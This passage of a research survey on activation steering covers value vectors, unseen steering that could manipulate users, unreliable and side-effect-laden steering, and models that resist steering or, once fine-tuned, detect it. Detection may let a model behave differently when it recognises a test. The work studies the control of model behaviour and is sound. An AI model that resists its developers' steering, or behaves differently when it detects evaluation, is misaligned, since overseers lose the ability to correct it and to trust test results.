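In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between expected and actual similarities was 0.46 for differences of means and 0.51 for the best method, which used a sparse autoencoder. The correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. For vectors trained directly to produce the desired answers, the correlation was close to zero in both versions, even though these vectors raised the target value nearly as well in the base model. A vector can evidently change the answers about one value without capturing how that value relates to others.

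Some of the match may arise because annotators often gave one argument several value labels, so related values could share examples. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test with about half the examples carrying a single label, the correlation for differences of means fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

They also steered towards one value at a time and measured how often the model chose answers that expressed each of the others. With the differences of means and similar methods, neighbouring values gained more than opposing ones. The paper describes this as suppressing the opposing values, but the result doesn't show that they fell, because the analysis first subtracts the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value. For example, if a benevolence vector raises universalism by 8 points and power by 2, and all the averages are 5, then universalism scores +3 and power −3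 after the subtraction, even though power rose.

Other studies only partly reproduced Schwartz's circle. Jin and colleagues found that values from the same group had similar vectors, but so did security and self-direction, which should conflict according to Schwartz's theory. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two values at once. The effects roughly added up for similar values, but with opposed values the models tended to favour one. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) mapped how values influence each other inside a model and found a structure markedly different from Schwartz's.

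The evidence that raising one value also raises its neighbours is stronger than the evidence that it lowers its opposites. People also fit the circle only approximately, so a perfect match was unlikely. A developer who wants to reduce a model's emphasis on power should measure that emphasis directly, because raising universalism may not lower it.

### The dispute over unseen steering

Users can rarely tell that a steering vector or a system prompt is shaping an answer. Researchers who work on value steering see both a good reason to use it and a serious danger in doing so.

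Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue for steering values on the grounds that many personal questions have no single right answer, yet standard training gives every user a model with the same priorities. In a sample of real chatbot requests, they found that a quarter of those seeking personal advice involved a conflict of values. An unsteered model isn't necessarily neutral, either. All three models that Kim and colleagues studied leaned liberal before steering.

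The case against steering values is that it could be used to manipulate people. Kim and colleagues warn that companies could deliberately bias a model's output and so bypass public debate about what is fair. Tam is mainly concerned that the people who use these systems every day cannot see the mechanism, which researchers needed full access to a model's internals to find. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept much of this. Advice that fits a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so the same profile could help someone who wants to influence that person. They don't think any change to the method can prevent this.

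ConVA made the model express the target value even when a prompt told it to play someone who rejected that value. Jin and colleagues present this as protection against malicious prompts. But it would also override a user who sincerely asked for a different outlook, and that user would have no way of knowing why the model didn't comply.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh would allow steering a model's values for an individual user if the user gives informed consent, can withdraw it, and knows when an answer has been tailored to them. These conditions rule out most unseen steering. They would also rule out making a model more traditional for everyone in a country, since nobody there has agreed to it and many will not share the average view.

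Tam's objection also applies to steering that users have chosen. Answers fitted to a person's political identity reinforce what that person already believes and weaken the shared understanding that democracy needs. The user's consent doesn't remove this harm, because it affects other people too. Tam's experiments don't show that models already fit their answers in this way, since they changed the activations directly and never tested whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's apparent party. Tam proposes using steering to test possible corrections, such as removing the partisan direction, but does not endorse a remedy.

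A settings page where users rank their own values, see the result and switch it off would meet Poole and Jahanbakhsh's conditions, but it would not satisfy Tam if everyone used it to get answers that match their own politics.

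## Unreliable results and side effects

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector raised the average gift in the dictator game, but the steered model may still have given less than before in some rounds. The average also doesn't measure any other effects the vector had on the model.

### The average moves but many inputs do not

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the reliability of steering on individual inputs, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, mostly from multiple-choice questions about personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the answer that showed the behaviour. The effect varied widely within every behaviour, and for several behaviours steering shifted the log-odds in the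 wrong direction on almost half the questions.

Suppose steering raises the log-odds by 2 on six questions and lowers them by 1 on four others. The average change is +0.8, which looks like a success even though the vector backfired on 40% of the questions. A shift in the wrong direction may not change the answer, because a model that strongly favours one option will usually still choose it.

For some behaviours, much of the variation came from the answer labels. A vector might work well when the desired answer was "B" and poorly when it was "A", or the reverse. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples they used to build the vectors, so balancing isn't a complete remedy. Reporting results separately for each label will at least reveal the problem.

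In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 behaviours in the same Llama model and tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to make each vector. Some prompts contained instructions, some contained five worked examples, and some already included the answer. All seven types raised the average, and none was clearly best. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least, and from 29% to 43% across prompt types.

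Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions depending on the prompt type, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Vectors from different prompt types still tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so rewriting the prompts is unlikely to fix a vector that steers poorly. Changing the model may not help either, because Tan and colleagues found that behaviours easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

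Agreement between the contrast pairs is a better predictor of success. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests a quick measure of it, the average length of the pairs' differences divided by the length of the steering vector. Two identical differences give a ratio of 1, while differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4) give 5/3, or about 1.67. Behaviours that were hard to steer had higher ratios.

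For most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs was nearly the same as one from 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. If the ratio is still high at 150 pairs, more pairs of the same kind will probably just give a steadier version of the same poor vector. Narrowing the definition of the trait and writing new pairs makes more sense.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours, perhaps because they scored open-ended answers, while Braun's team measured shifts between two fixed options. A vector that passes these checks therefore still needs testing on open-ended text.

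Steering trials often fail. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring peer, and collected 1.4 million answers. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the concept and still addressed the prompt. Between 11 and 23% succeeded, depending on the model and the method. Many of the answers were produced at steering strengths that were too weak or too strong, so a tuned vector would do better. But the strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts, so using a single strength for everything would also often fail.

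Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether a full answer will show too little of the concept, succeed or become incoherent. It compares the model's activations on those tokens with and without the steering vector. On concepts it had not been trained on, it scored about 0.7 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. An experimenter can use it to discard unsuitable steering strengths without generating and judging whole answers.

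Activations can also help explain why steering fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped failed prompts by the geometry of their activations. In the most common group, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the kind of concept, the prompt's activation had a negative projection on the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model does not represent the concept for such prompts, but a prompt with a strongly negative projection may just need stronger steering. In another 10 to 27% of failures, the activations were so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no consistent effect, which is a reason to try another layer. The groups were only moderately distinct, so some failures won't fit either description.

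If a steering vector works on some inputs and overshoots on others, its strength can be set separately for each input. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions of activation space, or basins, where small disturbances grow less through later layers. Its method picks a strength for each input that places the activation inside the intended basin. The paper demonstrates this by switching a model between languages with different scripts, where a single token shows whether the switch worked. Nobody has shown that traits such as honesty have equally clear basins.

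### Other traits move too

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough count of side effects. The team steered three small open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as taking the initiative or disclosing uncertainty. They tried each steering vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours.

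Each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, depending on the model. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The largest side effects were more than one point.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made answers more elaborate or terser, which changed initiative, depth of explanation and concision together. A vector meant to steer honesty could have the same effect, and a judge might mistake a thorough answer for a candid one. Length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects, so comparing answers of equal length would not remove most of them.

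In these models, the similarity between the directions of two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One problem is that the similarity between A and B is the same in either order, whereas the effect of steering towards A on B can differ from the effect of steering towards B on A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

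Later layers can cause this asymmetry because they transform the vector before it affects the output. Ong, Sim and colleagues estimate the effect of steering towards behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector, $W$ is a matrix that approximates what the next few layers do to it, and $r_j$ is the direction along which a probe reads behaviour $j$ after those layers. The researchers fitted $W$ and the probes using only unsteered text.

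In an invented example, the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probes measure along the same two directions. The layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5, even though the original vectors are at right angles. For the same reason, removing the overlap between two vectors may not stop them interfering. Ong, Sim and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which removing the overlap did not stop the interference.

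For the largest predicted effects, the formula predicted the sign correctly 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes under any steering. The formula is most useful for deciding which behaviours to test first.

These counts depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge model gave very similar results, but people who rated answers without knowing their source reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. This disagreement casts doubt on many individual side effects, though probably not on the finding that side effects are common.

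Ong, Sim and colleagues also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025) and Xiong and colleagues (2026), who found that steering for harmless aims can weaken safety behaviours such as refusal. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, so developers should measure refusal directly after steering, on both harmless and harmful requests.

Steering can also make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from three families as they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. At high strengths, the models invented facts that suited the target trait, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment led to more invention than steering for readability, presumably because a cheerful summary of a grim article needs positive details that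 the article doesn't contain. A judge that scores only tone and fluency would not detect invented facts, so summaries also need to be checked against their sources.

The summarisation study found few changes in properties other than the one being steered. One exception was Qwen3-32B, whose summaries became more negative when it was steered towards toxicity. Steering it for sentiment did not make its summaries more toxic. But the study measured only four properties, so it could easily have missed the kinds of side effects Ong, Sim and colleagues found.

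*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends two quick tests for damage to the model's general abilities. One runs the steered model on shortened versions of standard benchmarks, and the other measures how much worse it becomes at predicting high-quality text. If either test shows a problem, the simplest remedy is to lower the steering strength. In the summarisation study, a moderate strength combined with a prompt asking for the same property gave the best balance between control and quality.

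### Strength does not scale as expected

Experimenters usually assume that a larger multiple of a vector gives more of the same trait, and that adding two vectors gives both traits. These assumptions come from the linear representation hypothesis, and Chris Olah of Anthropic called them "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition" in 2024. Hewitt (2026) constructed a counterexample to each in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

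To test the first assumption, Hewitt trained a single direction $v$ along with four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steered the model towards one task, adding $\alpha_2 v$ towards another, and so on, with each strength producing only its own task. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. If strength only controlled intensity, the four settings would have produced four degrees of one behaviour.

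For the second assumption, he trained two vectors that each steered the model well towards their own task. Their sum steered it towards a third task unrelated to either. By analogy, a developer who added a vector for honesty to one for generosity could end up steering the model towards neither trait.

Both results are possible because a model's layers contain thresholds. Suppose one unit in a later layer switches on when the projection passes 2 and makes the model gloomy. Another switches on at 5, cancels the first unit's effect and makes the model write in French. Steering in the same direction then makes the model gloomy at strength 3 but makes it write in French at strength 6. Similarly, a unit that switches on only when two vectors are both present could produce a behaviour that neither causes alone. These units are hypothetical, and Hewitt's experiments show the behaviour but not the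 mechanism.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt trained them to make the desired responses likely while keeping the model's predictions close to normal, and this training may find directions that the model never uses. By contrast, a difference of means and the features of a sparse autoencoder both come from activations the model produced itself.

Hewitt sees no reason to call vectors made by averaging activations more natural than trained ones, and points out that an average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also strange. He argues that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less, so it would be odd to dismiss them as artificial. He thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should define naturalness formally and show that the definition rules out his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition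 may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* offers some support for Hewitt's doubts. If a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should be able to break the vector down into features that include one for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. The autoencoder could be partly responsible for this result, since its automatically generated feature labels are often wrong.

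Hewitt's experiments prove that a model can respond to one direction in several unrelated ways, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary vectors. For differences of means at moderate strengths, the evidence mostly points against it. Ong, Sim and colleagues found only minor departures from a straight line as they raised the strength, and Blas and colleagues found mostly straight lines for personality. The assumption seems safe enough as a rough guide, but only within a range that someone has tested.

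Trained vectors need more caution because training rewards the right behaviour only at the strengths it uses. The best-performing vectors in *Steer Like the LLM* are trained, and their strength also varies from token to token. Developers using such a method should test the whole range of strengths it may apply, including values between the main settings, and test any combination of vectors as if it were a new vector. They should also test subtracting a vector separately, since this can have much less effect than adding it, as with altruism in Qwen.

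### The effect disappears in a new setting

Tan and colleagues also built vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with an added system message or user instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The ranking of behaviours by how easily they could be steered stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average in the new settings.

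Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do. Building a second vector from prompts in the new setting and comparing the two there tests transfer directly. If the original has only half the effect of the new one, the format is a large part of the problem, and the new vector is the better choice.

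A vector that works on single replies may also work less well in conversation. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Pres and colleagues (2024) showing that single-reply tests overestimate how well steering works. Over many turns, prompted personas can fade, and fixed addition makes the model repeat itself more than selective steering does.

A steering strength that works in one model may not work in another. For vectors taken from a classifier, Fan and colleagues needed strengths more than 20 times smaller in a Llama model than in the Qwen and Gemma models, though all three had between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. In the summarisation study, both prompting and steering worked better as models grew. Prompting improved more, so steering beat it in small models but only matched it in large ones. Larger models also stayed coherent at strengths that made smaller models' text incoherent.

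### Do models notice or resist steering?

A model sometimes abandons a steered answer and starts again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions, began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The new explanation still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

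Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of about 4,900 trials. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so less than 1% of the time. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Size may not explain the difference, since the models also differ in architecture and training. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed cases where a model returned to the topic without comment.

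The restart may be a reaction to the text rather than to the altered activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did with the same kind of opening. The preceding words accounted for only about half of the improvement in staying on topic afterwards, since steered text improved about twice as much after a real correction as after an on-topic opening of the same length.

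McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 sparse autoencoder features linked to self-correction. Setting them to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, so they account for only part of it. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever its answer went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%. A system prompt that tells an agent to check its own work might therefore unintentionally weaken a steering vector's effect.

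The vectors in these experiments made the answers plainly irrelevant. A vector for generosity usually leaves the model on topic, so the text may contain little for it to correct. However, McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model cannot distinguish harmful from beneficial steering, and that resistance could interfere with both. Searching the output for phrases such as "wait, that's not right" would reveal cases where the model resists explicitly.

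Models can learn to detect steering without learning to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and what concept it carried. The best model detected steering 95.5% of the time on concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms on unsteered text. Yet on factual questions, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before fine-tuning.

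The models needed training to detect steering vectors this reliably, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary model will notice one. It still matters for tests that depend on the model being unaware of the steering. A model that can detect the vector may behave differently because it recognises a test. Comparing its answers with those it gives under a random vector of the same length would help to expose this.

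### Diagnosing a failure

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average improves but many inputs get worse | Contrast pairs disagree, or answer labels affect the result | Plot the change for each input; compare labels; compute the length ratio | Narrow the trait and write new pairs; vary strength by input |
| Steering has almost no effect on some prompts | Activations are unstable at that layer, or start far from the trait | Measure projections and sensitivity to small disturbances | Try another layer, then another strength |
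| Other traits change | Later layers link the traits | Score a broad list of behaviours, including refusal; add random vectors | Lower the strength; steer fewer tokens; rebuild the vector |
| The text fits the trait but contains false claims | Too much strength | Compare facts with the source | Use moderate strength with a prompt |
| A new strength or combination causes a different behaviour | Later layers respond non-linearly | Test intermediate strengths and the combined vector | Stay within the tested range |
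| The effect shrinks under a new prompt | The model's usual behaviour differs there | Compare with a vector built in that setting | Use the new vector |
| The model restarts its answer | Steering has pushed it off topic | Search for explicit corrections; remove self-checking instructions | Lower the strength or use a more relevant vector |
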